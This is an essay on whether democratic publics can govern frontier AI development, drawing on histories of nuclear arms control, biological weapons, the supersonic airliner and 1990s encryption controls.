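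Few decisions are truly urgent, even in nuclear strategy, which weakens the argument that democracies deliberate while their rivals act. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* (2026) describes a Pentagon directive that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release, and a worry among strategists about a "democracy speed gap". But Van Buuren notes that although a president has only minutes once enemy missiles are in flight, the United States expected in 1985 to have two or three days to consider a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. There is even more time to decide whether to cap training runs.

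*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that, for real emergencies, citizens set the permissible bounds of action in advance and review officials' conduct afterwards, while specialists diagnose the incident. Enow similarly favours standing expert bodies that act within limits set by elected representatives. Both proposals are delegation in Dahl's sense, and both work only if rules written in advance still fit the emergency. If recursive self-improvement compressed years of progress into months, specialists would have to fill the gaps in those rules with their own judgement, and a later review would come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

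Technical difficulty is a weaker reason for guardianship, since voters can take experts' advice without letting them decide. But it is hard to separate the facts that experts supply from the values that voters supply. Someone who wrongly believes that a model cannot help to design a bioweapon will accept a risk that they would refuse if they knew better. Dahl himself stressed how closely moral and factual judgements are entangled.

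Voters may also be careless about mistakes that harm other people. Americans could demand a cap that leaves Taiwan facing a better-armed China, or reject a cap and expose Brazilians to a danger they never accepted. Diplomats may understand those dangers better, but they answer to the same voters, and foreigners cannot dismiss them either. Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill's maxim that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they can protect themselves. That is a reason to give foreigners a say in the decision rather than a guardian, but no national election gives them a say.

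### Who counts as the public

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Van Buuren uses it to argue that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the people at risk live all over the world. The principle applies equally to AI that could escape human control. If Americans voted to go ahead, they would be accepting that risk for about eight billion people, of whom they make up roughly 4%. Stopping would also affect everyone, by delaying medicines that AI might help to discover and perhaps by shifting power towards China.

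The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, so nobody can list the eligible voters before knowing the decision. The principle also leaves open whether a person facing a small risk should count as much as one facing a large one. A worldwide vote would include hundreds of millions of people whose governments punish dissent. The principle is more useful for identifying who is left out of a decision than for deciding who should make it. It doesn't support guardians either, because they would exclude most of their own compatriots as well as foreigners.

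Some theorists would fill the gap with people chosen by lot. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Because such a body would take time to build, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) suggests starting with an online consultation run through the companies' chatbots, then adding live online deliberation, and finally national assemblies and referendums that feed into a global assembly.

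Landemore concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users may not represent humanity and the models summarising their views tend to understate moral differences. As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, governments that violated the resulting principles would damage only their reputations. That might influence a government that cares about its standing, but would hardly stop one that believes its security is at stake.

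### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, tries to give both experts and the public a role. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets out the demand for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work would proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right.

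Because both conditions must hold, neither scientists nor the public could end the ban over the other's objections. Dahl would probably have questioned the scientists' part, because "safely" covers both a technical question, how likely a system is to escape control, and a question of value, how unlikely is safe enough. The statement also requires public approval to lift the ban but sets no such test for imposing it. Its supporters can reply that an irreversible decision needs more consent than a decision to wait.

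Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. The conditions for lifting the ban do make it easy for a temporary measure to become permanent, since scientists may never agree on the safety of a system that nobody has been allowed to build.

The signatories didn't define buy-in. A poll would be the quickest measure, and a commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes one in which 64% opposed building superhuman AI until it is proven safe. But people answering a poll don't authorise anything, and different wording might reverse a narrow result. A statute does authorise something, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. Most legislators win office on other issues, though, so a bare majority in Congress might not reflect the public's view of superintelligence. Lawmakers could strengthen the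 test by requiring two votes with an election in between.

A referendum would put the question to voters directly, but the United States has no procedure for a national one, and a yes-or-no vote suits a simple ban better than a detailed licensing scheme. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents study a question, deliberate and make recommendations, can handle the detail. It shows what the public might think after learning more, but the rest of the public never authorised its members to decide. The most convincing form of public consent would be a statute passed after an assembly had reported or, in countries that hold them, a referendum, though either would give the consent of only one country.

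### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 to deliberate on AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies to a questionnaire. Of those who replied, 177 were willing to take part, and the organisers drew 40 members from them by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and politics. The assembly heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and then drafted and voted on proposals in groups and in full session.

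They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for human-made work. None would ban or cap the development of frontier models, although 63% of those who answered the earlier questionnaire were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did call in their preamble for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions autonomously. In an exit survey, they reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before.

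The lottery corrected some of the bias among volunteers, who were better educated and less right-wing than the people who had answered the questionnaire, but it couldn't correct for the roughly 90% who never replied. The organiser was an AI research centre, and its professor gave the introductory lecture. One proposal is for lasting research funding, with EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject may not notice what a lecturer leaves out.

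American exercises have covered narrower subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the country discussed a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. The organisers compared them with a control group of 273, which gives a better measure of how deliberation changes opinions. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 recommendations on their local government's use of AI. Neither group had to decide whether to slow frontier AI at the risk of falling behind China, the choice that divides Americans in polls.

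## When did public pressure limit nuclear weapons, and when did it fail?

Americans faced a similar choice during the Cold War, when many wanted to limit nuclear weapons that their government considered its main protection against the Soviet Union. Historians can now read much of what officials wrote privately at the time, which helps them distinguish limits the public forced on governments from limits governments wanted anyway.

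### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In the first months after Hiroshima, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Americans held views that were hard to reconcile. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90% expected other countries to build one soon. A month later, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the United Nations Security Council.

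Physicists who had worked on the bomb turned this unease into a demand for international control. They lobbied in Washington and campaigned in the press, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best known of them, wrote most of the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. He and his colleagues thought inspecting national programmes would never be enough, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon.

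President Harry Truman responded to the pressure by committing the country to the principle of international control before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. But he also needed support from Congress, so he chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives trusted, to lead the negotiations.

Baruch kept most of the report but toughened its terms. Punishment for violators would be certain, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would scrap its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the Americans would give up little until late in the process and could pull out before then. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed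 the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

Both countries kept building nuclear weapons throughout the talks. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

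Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". American officials wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, and many thought their monopoly would last for years. They thought so partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, used secrecy rules to silence scientists who disagreed, much as Dahl would have expected of a guardian. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

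Public pressure led the United States to make an offer, but it couldn't make the offer acceptable to Stalin. It also didn't stop either government from using the talks for propaganda, which Zaidi and Dafoe think was the main purpose of the talks by mid-1946. A government under pressure to seek an agreement can propose terms that its rival is bound to refuse, and then blame the rival.

### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

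Nuclear testing gave the public a more concrete grievance. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one man's death. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, but its own studies raised concerns about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that enters food and collects in bones and teeth.

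Scientists in St. Louis measured children's exposure to nuclear fallout by asking parents to send in baby teeth. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the results suggested the average child born there in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. The physician Eric Reiss presented the findings to the Senate in support of a test ban. The teeth showed exposure, not illness, but parents could object to that exposure without a precise estimate of the harm. Deaths were harder to estimate, and a federal study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 in the United States.

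The pressure reached presidents partly through elections and partly through foreign opinion. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in 1956, favoured a test ban. Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked colleagues whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". When the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, the United States came under more pressure to respond. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing late that year and began negotiating a permanent ban. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

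Most campaigners wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, but negotiators failed to agree on one because underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States insisted on inspecting suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Kennedy administration thought eight to ten inspections a year would be enough, and Kennedy himself would have considered five or six, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. The United States wanted many inspections partly because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so highly classified that the error took years to find, and campaigners had no way to find it themselves.

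The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. They then agreed in only twelve days to ban tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have doomed the treaty in the Senate, but the Chiefs accepted it on conditions that included continued testing. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

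The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked as a public health measure, and strontium-90 in children's teeth fell sharply, but it did little to limit weapons. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. With most of the fallout gone, the campaign against testing lost the grievance that had made it popular, and the UN did not adopt a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996.

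The American and Soviet governments had their own reasons for the test ban. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers and above all a nuclear-armed China, and Khrushchev feared a West German bomb. Eisenhower's science advisers had told him in 1958 that stopping tests would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon.

### The MX missile in Nevada and Utah

Much of the opposition to the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads, came from people who lived where the government planned to put it. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter proposed hiding 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Trucks would move each missile around its own set of 23 shelters, so the Soviet Union would need at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all 200. Nevada Magazine (1982) puts the cost at $33.8 billion in 1980 dollars and reports that the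 Air Force's chief of staff, in an unguarded moment, described the region as "a giant sponge" for nuclear bombs.

Polls repeatedly found that at least two-thirds of Nevadans opposed the MX missile project. Some residents wanted the jobs, and the city council in Milford, Utah, voted to encourage the Air Force to put one of its main bases nearby, according to Bradley's *The MX Missile Project*. But ranchers who feared for their grazing land opposed the project, as did environmentalists, pacifists and the Western Shoshone, who sued the government for violating an 1863 treaty.

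In May 1981 the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church), to which about two-thirds of Utah's people belonged, joined the opposition to the MX missile basing plan. Their *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981) condemned the arms race in general, but also objected that one part of the country would bear "a highly disproportionate share of the burden" in an attack. Utah's governor predicted that the president would find the statement hard to ignore, according to Time's *Mormon leaders protest*.

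Opponents of the basing scheme had already failed in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted 250 to 152 in 1980 against an amendment to remove $500 million for it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *MX Missile I*. They had more success with Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, because many of them were his supporters and his close friend Paul Laxalt was a senator for Nevada. Taylor Rose, writing for the American Historical Association (2022), describes a reportedly bitter meeting between Reagan, Laxalt and Utah's Senator Jake Garn. Two weeks later, on 2 October, Reagan cancelled the shelters.

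Reagan denied that Laxalt had persuaded him. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1981), he said the Soviets could build extra missiles faster than the United States could build shelters, and just as cheaply. He may well have believed this military argument, since Time's *Wanted* notes that he had criticised the scheme as a candidate. But it doesn't fully explain what he chose instead. He put the first missiles into existing silos, which he had just described as vulnerable, and when a reporter pointed this out, he replied that strengthening the silos would gain time. The shelter plan's military weakness probably made it easier to drop, but his own voters' anger also gave him a political reason to drop it.

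Opponents in Nevada and Utah had stopped one of the largest construction projects in history, but they had not stopped the missile itself. Reagan wrote in his diary that day that he was going ahead with 100 missiles (Reagan 1981, *Diary Entry*). The Air Force eventually deployed 50 in Wyoming and kept the last in service until 2005.

### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

The nuclear freeze campaign had a national aim. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check on the other. Because both sides would stop together, supporters could say they were not asking for unilateral restraint.

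Campaigners for a nuclear freeze began with local votes. In 1980 organisers in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot as an advisory question, which did not bind the government. One of them remembers it in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* as "a marvelous tool for educating people". Two years later some 750,000 people rallied in New York, and voters across the country approved advisory freeze questions by wide margins, according to a history textbook from Macmillan.

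In May 1983, nine months after rejecting an immediate freeze by two votes, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but the Senate never passed it. The resolution was non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Reagan still said he could not "responsibly support" it as an answer to arms control (The Press, *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan*, 1983).

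Congress could do more with its control of spending. In December 1982 it refused Reagan the money to start manufacturing the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited this to the freeze campaign and called it the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. But the refusal only delayed the money. The House passed the freeze resolution and, later the same month, voted to release the MX funds, so many members evidently felt able to support both.

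The dispute over the movement's influence centres on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan signed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987. The treaty went further than a freeze for one class of weapon, because the two countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total. They kept their intercontinental missiles, submarines and bombers.

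In Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012), activists argue that the freeze created the conditions for Reagan to stop refusing to negotiate. But Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have intermediate-range missiles, in November 1981, before the freeze had become a national force. Public pressure may still have influenced him, but *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* points out that the White House was then more worried about protests in Europe, where it planned to station new missiles. From the spring of 1982, officials took the American movement seriously enough to set up a special group to counter it. This shows that they feared the movement's effect on voters, but it isn't evidence that they had changed their policy.

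Reagan's admirers credit his firmness instead. Reagan argued that if the United States cancelled the MX missile without getting anything in return, the Soviet Union would have no reason to give up its own weapons. After meeting him in September 1983, Margaret Thatcher warned that the new missiles would go to Europe by the end of the year if talks failed, according to the Reagan Library's *Meeting With Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher of the United Kingdom* (1983). The United States deployed them, and four years later the Soviet Union accepted terms close to the zero option and destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States.

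But the deployments first drove the Soviet negotiators out of the talks, and agreement came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who gives protest much of the credit for nuclear restraint, argues that Western campaigners influenced Gorbachev's thinking and made Reagan more willing to negotiate. The freeze campaign probably helped keep arms control on Reagan's agenda before the 1984 election. It is much harder to show that the campaign produced the treaty, because Reagan could not have signed it without a change of leader in Moscow.

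### Sweden and New Zealand

Some smaller democracies gave up more than the United States did. Sweden worked towards a bomb after the Second World War, and in 1954 its military commander publicly called for one. The women's federation of the governing Social Democratic Party opposed it, and campaigners outside the party followed. In 1958 the government postponed the decision but let defensive research continue. During the delay, public opinion turned against the bomb, and officers began to see how much money it would take from their other forces. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

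New Zealand never tried to build a bomb, but its voters objected to visits by American warships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. In 1984 they elected a Labour government that had promised to ban such visits. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons, so in 1985 New Zealand turned one away. The United States suspended its security commitment to New Zealand the following year. New Zealand's parliament still passed the ban into law in 1987, and it remains in force.

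Alliance protection explains only part of this. Sweden belonged to no alliance, but its officials secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war and could reasonably hope that the United States would not let the Soviet Union take the country. That hope made it easier to do without nuclear weapons. New Zealand kept its ban after losing the American guarantee, so the ban can't have depended on that guarantee. New Zealand's distance from any likely attacker mattered more, and it still had Australia as an ally.

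These choices also required less sacrifice because neither country was in an arms race. A Swedish arsenal might have helped to deter an invasion, but it could never have matched the Soviet one. New Zealand's ban sent American ships elsewhere but did not reduce the number of nuclear weapons in the world. New Zealanders accepted a real loss of protection to get the policy they wanted, which sceptics about democratic control have to explain. But their policy did not require them to let an enemy take the lead in weapons.

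### Protest, taboo or state interest

Wittner argues in his history *The Struggle Against the Bomb* that without mass protest, governments would have done far less to restrain nuclear weapons. The test ban is his best evidence. Eisenhower and Dulles worried in private about world opinion years before any treaty, when their own weapons officials wanted to keep testing. It is hard to see why they would have overruled those officials and stopped testing if there had been no outcry over fallout.

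In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that since 1945 people have come to regard the use of nuclear weapons as morally unthinkable, and that this helps explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. Her explanation overlaps with Wittner's, because protesters helped create the taboo. The taboo took time to form, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite a 1947 poll in which a majority of Americans were willing to start an atomic war. The taboo on use also did not stop governments from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

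Those who think states follow only their own interests can point to the terms of each limit. The superpowers gave up atmospheric tests when they could still test underground, and Reagan gave up the desert shelters for the MX missile but kept the missile. In 1946, when international control would have ended the American monopoly and the Soviet bomb project, neither country gave up anything. It is harder to explain by interest alone why governments acted when they did, or why New Zealand risked its alliance with the United States to keep nuclear-armed ships out of its ports.

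The explanations work best together. Protest made some limit politically necessary, and officials then chose the one that reduced military strength least. Campaigners did best when the harm was visible and affected people's own families or land, as with strontium-90 in children's teeth or missile shelters on grazing land. They were much less successful at limiting the growth of the arsenals, which threatened everyone but had not yet hurt most voters.

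### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between AI and nuclear weapons come up repeatedly in these studies. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and there is no consensus on its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show what not to do even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. She takes the Baruch Plan, for example, as a warning that rivals will not regard an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An AI treaty that capped training at a level only American companies had reached would invite the same objection.

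Public pressure on AI faces different conditions than public pressure on nuclear weapons did. Campaigners against nuclear testing could point to Hiroshima and to measurements of fallout, whereas the worst dangers of frontier AI are still forecasts. Governments ran the early bomb projects, so the public had to persuade officials to restrain themselves. Limits on AI mostly fall on companies, which legislatures routinely regulate, but those companies can lobby against the limits and have customers who would miss their products. Compliance with an AI treaty would also be harder to check, because software is harder to detect than reactors and test explosions.

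The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that a country can have enough nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, further weapons add little to its security, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Hatz reports a related argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. Officials accepted several nuclear limits because they already had plenty of weapons or another way to improve them. A government that believes it can never have enough AI has less to spare, so nuclear history may make public pressure look more powerful than it would be against an AI race.

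AI could also give governments a motive for restraint that nuclear weapons mostly did not. A stockpile of bombs threatened the other side far more than its owner, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm their own country first. Officials who took that danger seriously would have a selfish reason to accept limits, even while their country was ahead.

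## What happened with other technologies that states called essential?

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, which can infect the side that releases them. Two years later Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner that three presidents had supported as important to national leadership. In the 1990s the government itself wanted to limit encryption, but companies, courts and campaigners got most of the restrictions removed.

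### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, and by the 1960s its arsenal included anthrax. President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He ended offensive work, ordered the stocks destroyed and confined research to defences such as vaccines. He did not wait for a Soviet commitment, which makes this one of the clearest cases of unilateral restraint by a great power.

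Public anger helped start the process, though most of it concerned chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army site that had just tested nerve gas. Protesters also objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Under this pressure the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked in 1969 for a full review of policy. But Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept the chemical stockpile, promising only not to use lethal chemicals first. Protest can explain why he had to make a decision, but not why he gave up biological weapons rather than chemical ones.

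The weapons' low military value explains the choice better. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter germ attacks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that germ weapons were cheap, so perfecting them would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Saving money was a minor consideration, because the programme cost tens of millions of dollars a year when the defence budget was about $80 billion. The weapons did have some military value. Trials in the Pacific had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability.

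The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials could accept such weak terms because the United States had already given up the weapons and didn't need them to answer a Soviet attack. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974.

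The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

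The United States did not fully comply either. Senate investigators found in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's orders. The amount was tiny next to the Soviet programme, but the case shows that agencies don't always obey when a president decides to give up a weapon.

The Soviet deception harmed the United States less than a sceptic about treaties might expect. It did not shift the balance of power, because the Soviet Union could not have used the germs on a large scale without risking nuclear retaliation. The people known to have died were Soviet citizens. But for years Americans were at risk from these weapons, and their government didn't know the extent of the arsenal and had few vaccines against it. After the Soviet collapse, the United States also had to pay to secure laboratories and keep weapons scientists from selling their skills.

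Cheating on an AI agreement might harm the other side more than Soviet cheating on the ban on biological weapons did. The Soviet weapons were useless until a war began, whereas a country with a secret lead in AI could use it every day, for research or to break into a rival's computers, and nuclear weapons would do little to deter that.

### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic transport, or SST, was to carry nearly 300 passengers at about 1,800 miles an hour. President John F. Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am ordered the British-French Concorde. The Soviet Union was also building a supersonic airliner, the Tu-144. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) describes how foreign competition turned a leisurely research effort into a national project, for which the government agreed to pay 90% of the development costs.

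Supporters of the supersonic transport (SST) thought that such aircraft were inevitable. Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada believed that the only question was who would build them. Others answered the environmental objection by arguing that the United States should build one because foreign manufacturers would care less about pollution. In March 1971 unions and manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements with a picture of the Soviet Tu-144, which they called "the best that rubles could buy".

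For years these arguments won easily. The Senate rejected attempts to cut the funding by 58 votes to 31 in 1966, 54 to 19 in 1967 and 58 to 22 in December 1969. But a year later it voted 52 to 41 to delete the entire $290 million that the Nixon administration had requested.

Early critics complained about the sonic boom, but by 1970 scientists also worried that exhaust in the stratosphere, where it can remain for one to three years, might destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Their estimates of the harm varied enormously. The physicist James McDonald expected about 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and the chemist Harold Johnston predicted that 500 aircraft could halve the ozone within a year. A study sponsored by MIT tended to discount the danger to ozone but recommended monitoring.

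Bell thought the uncertainty helped the SST's opponents because supporters could not rule out serious harm. Senator William Spong of Virginia decided that if the arguments were inconclusive, he would side with the environmentalists until someone proved them wrong. This is encouraging for people who want to limit AI, because ozone loss was a forecast, as the worst dangers of frontier AI are. But the SST's opponents could also point to noise and sonic booms that people had already heard.

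Opponents also objected to the cost. Kennedy had set a limit of $750 million, but NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance* reported that the government had spent about $864 million by March 1971. No American SST had yet flown. Supporters said that royalties from 300 sales would repay the public and that stopping would waste the money already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson mocked this last argument, telling senators it would be even more powerful once the waste had reached $1.8 billion.

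To support the leadership argument, officials warned that the American share of the non-communist market for jet airliners would fall by 15% if Concorde and other new European aircraft succeeded. Opponents answered that the United States would still have 69% of that market.

As support weakened, the administration stopped defending a whole fleet and asked for money to finish two prototypes. It argued that two aircraft could not damage the atmosphere and that testing them would answer the environmental questions. AI developers can make a similar case for training a model to find out whether it is safe. But the narrower request undermined the financial case for the SST, because the government could not count on royalties from hundreds of sales if it might stop after the prototypes.

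In 1970 supporters of the SST twice used a procedural motion to prevent a direct roll-call vote in the House. The House then began recording how each member voted on amendments of this kind, which made it harder for members to avoid responsibility. On 18 March 1971 it voted by 217 to 204 to end the funding, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*. Six days later the Senate refused, by 51 to 46, to restore $134 million for the prototypes (LCV's *1971 Scorecard Vote* gives the sum). The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that Nixon had lobbied undecided senators until the last moment. In May the House reversed its decision by 201 to 195, but the Senate did not reverse its own.

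Three years later Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress, asking why they had voted as they did. Most of those who said they had switched to opposing the SST still liked the idea of the plane but thought it cost too much, or wanted to spend the money on ordinary transport first. Only a minority had switched for environmental reasons. Many members never replied, and some who did may have misremembered, but the answers support Bell's conclusion that neither the economic nor the environmental objection could have defeated the SST alone.

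Nixon feared that the Senate's vote against funding a supersonic airliner might reverse "America's tradition of staying in the vanguard of scientific and technological advance" (*Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, 1971). But winning the race to build one would have brought little benefit. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. American manufacturers kept their lead with slower aircraft such as the Boeing 747.

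The cancellation of the supersonic transport (SST) is good evidence against claims that a technology is inevitable, but weaker evidence that voters can overrule a claim of national security. Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky opposed the plane after hearing that the armed forces had no use for it. Congress also only had to stop funding the plane. Boeing remained free to build it with its own money and chose not to. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money from investors, so a legislature would have to pass a prohibition to stop them, which is harder than refusing a budget request.

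### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the FBI feared losing the ability to tap telephones.

The controls mainly limited the length of encryption keys. Companies could usually export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In August 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days using spare time on ordinary computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machines more than 1,400 years.

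In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that Americans voluntarily adopt the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the authorities decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. In a Time/CNN poll of March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it was. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while disabling the government's access. Few people bought telephones with the chip, and the scheme failed.

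The export controls lasted longer, but they were fundamentally weak because encryption is mathematics and anyone can copy it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, so a foreigner could legally buy a copy and scan the pages. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

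American companies therefore complained that they were losing sales without making the country any safer. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. More than 250 of the 435 members of the House sponsored a bill to relax them. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000, before a final judgment.

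Officials had often suggested that critics would think differently if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew. A National Research Council committee, most of whose members received security clearances, reviewed the secret evidence and concluded in 1996 that the country could debate encryption policy adequately without it. Opponents of guardianship such as Dahl could cite this as a case where secrecy did not justify leaving the decision to officials.

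The outcome is less encouraging for people who want limits on AI, because the coalition that defeated the security claim wanted less government control and included some of the country's richest companies. AI companies could use the same arguments about lost sales and free speech against a cap on training.

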